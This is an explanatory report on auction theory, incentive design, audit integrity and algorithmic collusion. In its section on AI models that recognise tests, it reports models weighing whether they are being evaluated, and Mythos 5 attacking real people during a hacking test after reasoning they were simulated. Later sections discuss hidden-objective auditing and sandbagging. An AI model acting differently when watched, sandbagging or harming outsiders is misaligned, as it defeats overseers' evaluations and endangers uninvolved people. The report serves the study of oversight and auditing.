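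Later theory complicates the fairness argument somewhat. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) proved that under the Boston mechanism sincere students in effect lose priority to sophisticated ones. But *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) showed that when schools sort applicants into only a few broad priority classes, many sincere students can prefer the Boston mechanism and many sophisticated ones can prefer deferred acceptance. Families can also compete in ways that no ranking procedure affects, such as paying more for a home within walking distance of a good school. England also banned procedures similar to the Boston mechanism, known as "First Preference First", in 2007, according to a timeline in Pathak's lecture slides for ABFER, an economics research body.

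### How bad can self-interest make things?

Strategy-proof rules are not always practical. To learn exactly what bidders want, a seller of 30 different items would have to ask for a bid on every combination, which means more than a billion bids from each bidder. Sellers usually auction the items separately instead, and the bidders have to strategise. The designer then needs to know how much harm the strategising can do.

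The price of anarchy measures this harm. It is the total welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by the highest total welfare possible, so a value of 1 means that self-interest does no harm. Some papers use the inverse, including *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026). In an auction, total welfare is the bidders' gains plus the seller's revenue. The payment cancels out, so for a single item the total is the value that the winner places on it.

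Finding the equilibria of a first-price auction is very hard when the bidders differ, but a short argument gives a bound without finding them. Let v be the highest value any bidder places on the item, and let p be the winning bid. The argument starts with what the bidder with value v would have earned by bidding v/2.

- If v/2 would have won, the bidder would have earned v − v/2 = v/2, which is at least v/2 − p.
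- If v/2 would have lost, the bidder would have earned nothing. But then the winning bid p must be at least v/2, so v/2 − p is zero or less.

In both cases, a bid of v/2 earns at least v/2 − p. In equilibrium no bidder can gain by changing its bid, so this bidder must already be earning at least that much. The others earn at least zero, since they could always bid nothing. Adding the seller's revenue p gives

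total welfare ≥ (v/2 − p) + p = v/2.

The price of anarchy is therefore at least one half. The proof doesn't require knowing how any program chooses its bids. It also works when bidders choose at random or don't know each other's values, because each bidder can still calculate half its own value. The proof then averages both sides of the inequality.

Replacing v/2 in the argument with a carefully chosen random bid raises the guarantee from one half to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, proved that if the bidders' values are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5 percent. Earlier researchers had narrowed it only to between 74.3 and 86.9 percent. In the worst case, one bidder with a fixed high value faces many weaker bidders, who each rarely win but together win often enough to cause this loss of efficiency. *The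 Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) shows that in the worst markets even the best equilibrium does no better than 1 − 1/e², so steering bidders towards a better equilibrium would not improve the guarantee. If the bidders' values are correlated, the exact figure falls to 1 − 1/e.

The 63 percent guarantee also holds when many items are sold in separate first-price auctions, provided that winning one item never makes another more valuable. Value can be lost when bidders fail to coordinate. In one of Roughgarden and colleagues' examples, two bidders each want one of two identical items, and each can bid on only one. Each picks at random, so half the time they pick the same item and the other item goes unsold. On average they get 1.5 items' worth of value out of a possible 2.

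Simple auctions have no comparable guarantee for items that are worth more together. A phone company that needs licences in two neighbouring regions may bid too little for fear of winning only one, or it may win only one and find it nearly useless. To avoid this, a designer would have to let such companies bid on packages of licences, which brings back the problem of too many combinations.

The guarantee can still hold when the bidding software is restricted. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* studies bidders that cannot set each bid separately and must multiply all their values by the same number. Such a bidder can still bid half its value in every auction by setting that number to one half. The simple proof therefore still applies if the auctions are first-price, the value of winning several auctions is the sum of their separate values, and the bidder has no budget limit.

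### Bidders that learn

These results assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium, which is a lot to ask of a program that has just entered a market. In practice, many programs bid repeatedly and adjust to what has worked. The proof can be extended to them with the help of regret, which measures how much more a bidder would have earned, looking back, had it always made the best single bid. Over T rounds, bidder i's average regret is

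Rᵢ = max over b of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(b, others' bids in round t) − uᵢ(actual bids in round t)]

where uᵢ is the bidder's payoff and b is a fixed bid. The formula holds the other bidders' bids as they were, even though they might have reacted to a change.

Suppose each bidder's value stays the same throughout. Always bidding v/2 would have earned the bidder with the highest value an average of at least v/2 − p̄, where p̄ is the average winning bid. That bidder's actual average payoff can fall short of this by no more than its regret. Every other bidder could have earned zero by always bidding nothing, so its average payoff is no lower than minus its own regret. Adding these payoffs to the seller's average revenue p̄ gives

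average welfare ≥ v/2 − (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ).

If the highest value is $100 and three bidders have average regrets of $2, $1 and $1, average welfare is at least $46. Many simple learning algorithms push average regret towards zero over many rounds. One of them gives each possible bid a weight and raises the weights of bids that would have earned more. As regret approaches zero, the guaranteed welfare approaches half the highest value, or 63 percent of it with the better choice of random bid.

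This largely answers the concern of Chawla and colleagues that regulation must keep up with increasingly sophisticated algorithms. The guarantee does not depend on which learning method a bidder uses, and better methods usually have lower regret, which strengthens the guarantee. Bidders who learn poorly weaken it, but only by as much as their own regret.

For bidders with fixed values and no regret, 63 percent is the exact figure for a single item. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, pointed out that in the example behind this figure, a bidder sometimes bids more than the item is worth to it, which is odd. If nobody bids above its value, the guarantee rises to about 81 percent.

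### Who gets the welfare

A guarantee of total welfare does not protect any particular person's share of it. Feldman and colleagues showed that when bidders have no regret, the seller's average revenue can be as low as 26 percent of the second-highest value. In their worst case, two bidders value the item equally. If both value it at $100, total welfare is $100 whoever wins, so the price of anarchy is 1. Yet the seller may receive only $26 on average, while the bidders keep $74. Feldman and colleagues compare this to self-sustaining implicit collusion. Low calibrated regret, a stricter standard for learning bidders, would prevent it in this setting.

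The measure also equates the value a bidder places on something with what the bidder is willing to pay. A family that would give up a month's wages for it therefore counts no more than a rich family that would barely notice spending the same sum. Boston's school committee argued for changing the mechanism mainly because it was unfair to parents who did not know how to use it strategically, and nobody had measured the total welfare at stake.

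Market efficiency, measured this way, leaves out people outside the market. An auction for advertising space could be perfectly efficient while selling every slot to a fraudulent lender, because the measure includes what the lender gains and the website earns but not what borrowers lose. Economists can sometimes correct this by charging participants for the harm they cause, as a pollution tax does. But someone then has to do an auditor's work of finding and measuring that harm.

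Finally, a lower bound on efficiency does not guarantee good performance. A market that reaches 86.5 percent of its potential still loses $13.5 million of every $100 million in possible value. Most markets should do better than their worst case. For example, a first-price auction is fully efficient when bidders' values come from the same distribution. But measuring how efficient a particular market is requires data from that market.

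### Whether rules for knaves make knaves

Treating people as knaves may also change how they behave. In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, Frey (2002) argued that laws which express distrust can destroy citizens' goodwill towards the state. He still wanted laws strict enough to deter exploitation, but he thought they should also convey trust, and that referendums would help sustain civic virtue.

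The best-known evidence comes from six day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Parents were then late twice as often, and when the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, the lateness continued. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, suggests that the fine turned lateness into something parents could buy. He reviewed 41 experiments and concluded that incentives usually weaken ethical motives, though they sometimes strengthen them. A separate survey by Frey and a co-author found that this weakening can in specific cases outweigh the ordinary effect of a price.

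Bowles gives four explanations. An incentive can signal that selfishness is appropriate in the situation. It can teach people more selfish habits over time. It can reduce their sense of acting freely. And it can reveal that whoever set it distrusts them or wants to profit at their expense.

These explanations hardly apply to an ordinary bidding program. A program that maximises a fixed payoff treats a fine as a cost from the start. It cannot feel insulted, and although it may learn new habits under a new rule, it has no sense of duty or other ethical motive for the rule to displace. This is less certain for programs built on language models. They learn from human writing, so the wording of a rule might affect how they behave. Bowles's experiments were all on people, so they cannot show whether it does.

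The objection is stronger when applied to the operators, because they are people. Whoever decides what payoff a program should maximise may have scruples. Orbitz kept its promise of unbiased displays even though airlines owned it. If a rule treats every ranking as an attempt to make money, staff at such a company could conclude that neutrality is no longer their job. Hume's remark about groups suggests that companies have less of this restraint to lose than individuals do, but they may still have some.

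The evidence on crowding out is at least as troubling for audits. In one experiment that Bowles describes, Colombian villagers who depended on the forest for their living played a game about sharing a similar resource. At first they took less than purely selfish players would have. Some groups then faced monitoring and fines too small to make overuse unprofitable. They complied for about two rounds, but by the last three they were behaving almost entirely selfishly. In other groups, the players could talk to one another but not make binding promises, and they took less than before. An operator that expects occasional inspections and modest penalties is in much the same position as the villagers who faced fines.

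Second-price auctions and deferred acceptance work differently, because they threaten nobody. They remove the reward for deception, so participants can be honest without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Bowles describes a related effect among students at Hokkaido University, who contributed more to a common fund when they knew that others would be punished for not contributing, although their own incentives were unchanged. They seem to have wanted to cooperate as long as nobody could take advantage of them. Boston's honest families may have felt the same way about families that acted strategically. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a reply to this line of criticism, argues more broadly that politics itself turns people into knaves and that constraints cultivate virtue better than their absence does. A similar point applies to markets in which scrupulous companies lose business to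 unscrupulous ones, as airlines did when their competitors owned the reservation system.

The objection is strongest where good results depend on effort that no rule can specify, such as when an engineer reports a flaw nobody else has noticed. Bowles reports an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which people playing employees chose how much to produce, and those playing employers could first impose a minimum. Employees produced less when their employer imposed one, and employers who imposed a low minimum earned about half as much as those who imposed none. A regulator that relies on companies to volunteer information has reason not to treat them as knaves when seeking that information, even if it designs the market on the assumption that they are.

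## Whether an audit can be trusted when the audited party has something to hide

An operator with something to hide can defeat an audit through the system or through the auditor. The system may behave better under test than in ordinary use, so that even an honest auditor records misleading results. Or the auditor may see a problem and leave it out of the report, usually because the operator is paying for the report. Better tests don't prevent an auditor from leaving out what they find.

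### Volkswagen's clean laboratory results

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on their exhaust pipes. American rules limited the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, to about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both met the limit in the standard laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reports that both emitted far more on the road. The Jetta averaged 0.61 to 1.5 grams per kilometre depending on the route, about 15 to 35 times the limit, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit.

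Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found their road emissions were still too high. In September 2015, with approval of its 2016 models in doubt, the company admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and ran the emission controls at full strength only during the test. The Environmental Protection Agency put emissions in ordinary driving at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

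The exhaust in the laboratory really was clean, so more accurate measurements there would not have helped. Regulators want every car to take the same test, so that results are comparable and a manufacturer that fails cannot blame the route or the weather, but a test that never changes is easy to recognise.

A week after accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would look for such software by testing cars under conditions they might meet in normal use. The European Union made road tests compulsory for newly approved models from September 2017. Its laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre. Road tests of 15 modern diesels, published in 2014, had found average emissions of about seven times that, or some 560 milligrams. The limit in the new road test was at first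 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and from January 2020 it was 1.43 times for new models, or about 114 milligrams. The rules restrict the test to certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a car could in principle pass and still pollute heavily outside them.

People also behave better when they expect an inspector. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audits across industries, cites a study of 205 hospitals in England whose patients found them cleaner during inspection periods. It cites another study that found unannounced visits to nursing homes more informative about the quality of care, although announced visits may be better at revealing organisational problems.

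### How much a set of queries can guarantee

An operator can also answer every query honestly and change the model once the auditor has gone. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) studied what an auditor can still conclude in that case. They call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays accurate for every model the operator could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers.

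Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, half of them from each of two groups. The auditor queries a share q of each group and finds acceptance rates a₁ and a₂. The operator has to stand by those answers, but if its model is flexible enough to fit any pattern, it can accept or reject everyone else as it likes. The first group's real acceptance rate can then be anything from q·a₁, if the operator rejects all the others, to q·a₁ + (1 − q), if it accepts them all. The same is true of the second group, so the gap between the two can lie anywhere in the range

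q(a₁ − a₂) ± (1 − q).

The table compares this margin with the ordinary sampling error for a model that stays fixed and accepts half of each group.

| Applicants queried | Margin if the model stays fixed (95 percent confidence) | Margin if the operator can change the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±6 points | ±90 points |
| 5,000 | ±2 points | ±50 points |
| 9,500 | ±0.4 points | ±5 points |

An auditor who queries a model about 1,000 applicants and finds no difference can conclude that the model probably has a gap of less than 6 points, if the model is fixed. If the operator can change the model, the same answers are consistent with a gap of 90 points. Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help, because the margin depends only on how many applicants the auditor asks about. Godinot and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?*,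 showing that when a model can fit any data, no way of choosing queries does better than random sampling.

A rigid model is much easier to pin down. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose credit score, from 0 to 100, is above some cut-off. The auditor first asks about a score of 50. If the lender accepts it, the cut-off is lower, so the auditor asks about 25 next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the cut-off to within a tenth of a point, and the lender can't move it further than that without contradicting its answers. Ten scores picked at random would leave a range of about 18 points on average.

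Most commercial models are closer to the flexible case. Godinot and colleagues tested several common types of model and confirmed that those with more capacity to fit data were harder to audit robustly. This is a reason to prefer simple models, but Blattner and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because the lender in their analysis keeps the score that the regulator examined.

The worst case is extreme, though, because a lender that rejected everyone the auditor had not asked about would soon have no business, and a second audit would expose it. An operator can also use the cryptographic commitments described earlier to bind itself to one model, and the auditor then needs only an ordinary sample. But a commitment would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. To detect such cheating, an auditor needs either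 tests that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use or records of ordinary use.

### AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to recognise one test, whereas advanced language models can recognise many without being programmed to. The models have become better at this as their general abilities have grown.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind that announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96 percent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*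 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The 96 percent figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test, and the model could have acted no differently as a result. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far signs of test awareness were connected to something the model chose to do. The connection was clear in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

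In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight in the same circumstances, since the model may be behaving well because it suspects a test.

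This asymmetry matters most when a company argues that its models are safe. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they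 are right, the case for safety will weaken as models become more capable, even if the test results stay as good.

The engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars had a legal limit to compare their readings with. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly check. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but that is worth much less than confirming that the model is safe.

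### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether auditors report what they see comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence, but the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the required measurements and visits would have cost most of them considerably more. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

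Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one for comparison. The new arrangement had four parts:

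- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

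Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73 percent just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The surprise checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

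Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that could not choose or pay them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. But false reporting did not end. For airborne particles, 39 percent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with only 14 percent of the re-check readings.

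A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which were harshest for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

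The researchers used institutional design to improve the audits themselves. They treated auditors as self-interested and changed what a false report could earn them. They tested the four parts of the reform together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor paid from a central fund if nobody repeated the readings, and with re-checks alone, auditors could still hope to win clients by being known as lenient. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

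The trial did less to stop plants from changing their behavior for an audit. Plants in both groups knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could run their pollution controls just for that day. A surprise re-check might then have made an honest auditor look inaccurate.

### Who chooses the auditor in other industries

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health care, transport, environmental protection and other fields. All the systems gave auditors some access to confidential information, whereas outsiders who examine AI systems often struggle to get any. Where the audited party could choose and pay an outside auditor, an official body always had to accredit the auditor first. Only a minority required auditors to rotate between clients.

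The reviewed studies generally agree with the Gujarat trial. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested prefer lenient stations, and a station that fails cars loses customers. Stations that have other services to sell are more likely to pass cars that exceed the limits. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many people believe that Andersen's fear of losing this client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

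The evidence that rotating auditors solves that last problem is mixed. An auditor who stays with a client grows more lenient but also more expert, and expertise is valuable when it takes months to understand how a large platform handles its data. The case for checking the auditors themselves is stronger. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Like the re-checks in Gujarat, the board's inspections made auditors answer to someone besides the client. Auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies.

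Limited access can also undermine an independent auditor. One study found that factory audits by the accounting firm PwC had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. The company also required readers of the report to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Rules for such software can leave room for similar problems, as when New York City's proposal for hiring audits called for an "independent auditor" without specifying who would choose one.

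Few of these studies were randomised trials, so any one result could be due to differences between the firms. But the studies cover very different industries, and nearly all of those on how auditors are selected and paid found effects in the same direction.

### The audits now planned for AI companies and platforms

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dating from 29 September. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat, because every auditor will know that the company could replace them for reporting problems. The minimum standards for the companies'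 internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies and their auditors may settle what the first audits cover before the standards exist.

The government could copy Gujarat more closely by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a fund that all six companies contribute to, and having a second team repeat a sample of the work. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where more than 30 auditing firms took part each year. Far fewer organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, and some of them already work closely with the companies.

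METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms of an outside review can vary, even between the same two parties. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal version of the risk report to work from. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing. METR (2026) also evaluated Mythos 5.2 without payment, but the agreement let Anthropic review and edit the summary's text. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access could still lose that access.

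The terms have since improved. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. The company would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but outsiders cannot check how it reached those conclusions.

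METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a finding that an auditor beholden to the company would probably not have published.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, including those from their algorithms, to pay for an independent audit every year, and to publish the report. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, bars auditors from selling related services to the platform for a year before and after the audit, and stops an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules address the evidence on consulting fees and,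 to some extent, the evidence on familiarity, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

Large accounting firms such as EY and KPMG did much of the work for the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, had warned that such firms might standardise the audits and weaken them through subcontracts and tight timetables. They also describe a provision of the Act that is closer to the re-checks in Gujarat. Researchers at independent institutions can apply to regulators for access to a platform's data to study the risks it poses, and the platform must provide the data or offer an effective alternative. A researcher whom the platform neither chose nor pays could test some of an auditor's findings this way. But the Act does not tie an auditor's fee to whether its findings hold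 up when re-checked, and in Gujarat pay for accuracy seems to have mattered.

### Testing auditors with planted faults

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same chimney two weeks later and get a figure that everyone accepted as true. There is no such figure for an AI model's hidden faults unless someone planted them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it.

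AI researchers have begun to test whether auditors can find what a model hides. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a concealed aim. Three teams found the aim, and the fourth, the only one limited to black-box access, did not. AISI later used a similar game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. These exercises measured what skilled researchers can find when they have every reason to report it, but an auditor who wants to please a client may find just as much and report less.

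A trial that covered both problems would give auditors a mix of faulty and sound systems without telling them which were which. The sound ones are necessary because otherwise an auditor who reported a fault every time would get a perfect score. In half the cases, chosen at random, the operator would select and pay the auditor. In the other half, a regulator would choose the auditor and a central fund would pay. Further random divisions could separate the effect of re-checks from the effect of paying for accuracy, which the Gujarat trial could not do. Suppose auditors reported 90 percent of the faults under one arrangement and 70 percent under the other. By the sample-size formula used earlier for selection rates, the trial would need about 59 faulty systems under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Preparing that many systems would take a lot of work, but this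 seems a modest burden compared with relying for years on audits that don't work.

To learn whether models behave differently under test, auditors could draw a random sample of a model's real work from the operator's records, have someone other than the operator confirm that the records were complete, and compare the rate of misconduct with the rate in tests of similar work. The samples would have to be very large because serious misconduct is rare. If the rates agreed for several successive models, test results would deserve more trust than they do now, even if the models often suspected a test. If misconduct were more common in real work, auditors would have to rely on the records instead. The comparison could also reveal faults that nobody had thought to plant, if the people reading the records recognised them.

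## Whether the guarantees of a well-designed market hold when its participants learn

The efficiency guarantees for auctions apply to bidders that have reached an equilibrium or have low regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned them much more. Programs in use may meet neither condition. Many learn by trial and error while their competitors' programs do the same, and in simulations such programs often settle on prices that benefit only their operators. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when programs charge more than the competitive price, or bid less, without any agreement between their operators.

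### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, one of the simplest ways for a program to learn from experience. The program keeps a table that estimates how much each action will earn in each situation, including later profits. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random. It then corrects the estimate for the action it took:

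new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets the weight on new experience, and the discount factor δ sets the weight on the next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 100. If the program earns 8 and its best estimate for the next situation is also 100, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 95), or 100.45. Each step is small and changes only one entry, so learning is slow.

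In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each sold a slightly different product that cost 1 to make, and chose among 15 prices. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs remembered only the prices of the previous period, so each had a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. They could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

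The programs almost always ended up charging more than the competitive price. On average they gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the main version of the experiment, the share was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Differences in costs and random changes in demand reduced this share only moderately.

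High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to collude, because each might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and observed the other's response. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The price cut lowered the first program's total profit by 3 to 4 percent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The programs had in effect learned to punish price cuts and then return to high prices, although nobody had programmed them to do either.

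### Collusion or slow learning

One objection is that the programs took too long to settle down, about 850,000 periods with middling settings. That is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour, and more than a year and a half for one that changes them every minute. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices started to rise much earlier, and they chose a slow method because it was easy to interpret. An operator could also train its program in a simulation before using it, but the simulation would have to include a realistic competitor.

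A deeper dispute concerns why prices stay high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which the threat of punishment sustains high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Customers overpay in both cases, but the remedies differ because better learning would end spurious collusion but might make genuine collusion more stable.

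The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed are good evidence of genuine collusion in their market. They also found that profits were close to competitive when the programs had no memory and so could not punish anyone. But in other simulated markets, programs without memory have kept prices high for a long time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves that in a broad class of such markets these programs must eventually reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting, though the time this takes grows extremely fast as they put more weight on future profits. This is partly because the experiments are random. A program that has learned to rate a low price poorly may try it again at a lucky moment, raise its estimate and undo the progress. When Xu and Zhao stopped even one of the two programs from trying unprofitable actions, prices became competitive in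 a manageable time.

Part of the problem is that ordinary Q-learning corrects one estimate at a time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations by Asker and colleagues in which programs colluded much less when they were given a little economic information, such as the fact that customers buy less when prices rise. Commercial pricing software probably includes at least that much. Evidence from real markets is more limited. Margins at German petrol stations rose with the adoption of pricing software, but Xu and Zhao call this indirect evidence of collusion.

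### Why first-price auctions failed

If learning programs can collude under some rules and not under others, a market designer could choose rules that prevent collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested this with two Q-learning programs that bid against each other repeatedly for identical items. Both valued each item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They kept no record of past auctions beyond their estimates of each bid's payoff, and received only their own results. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each experiment 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run.

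In theory, the auction format should not matter, because the only equilibrium of a single auction is for both programs to bid 0.95, whether the winner pays its own bid or the second-highest. In the second-price auction, the programs learned to bid 0.95 and the seller received 0.95 per item, but in the first-price auction the seller received 0.24 on average.

The objection that algorithms learn too slowly is weaker for ad auctions than for shop prices. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the *New York Times* website alone sells more than 25 million advertising slots a day, so a million auctions take about an hour, although each advertiser wants only some of the slots.

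To find out why the formats differed, Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations:

- A second-price auction has a bid that is best whatever the competitor does, which might make it easier to learn. But when they mixed the two payment rules, the programs still bid competitively under mixtures close to second-price, where no such bid exists.
- Fewer of the higher bids are profitable in a first-price auction, so random experiments might miss them. But the gap remained when the programs could try only the bids next to their current one.
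- The programs might have had more trouble finding low bids in the second-price auction. But when they started at 0.40, they climbed back to 0.95 in the second-price auction and stayed low in the first-price one.

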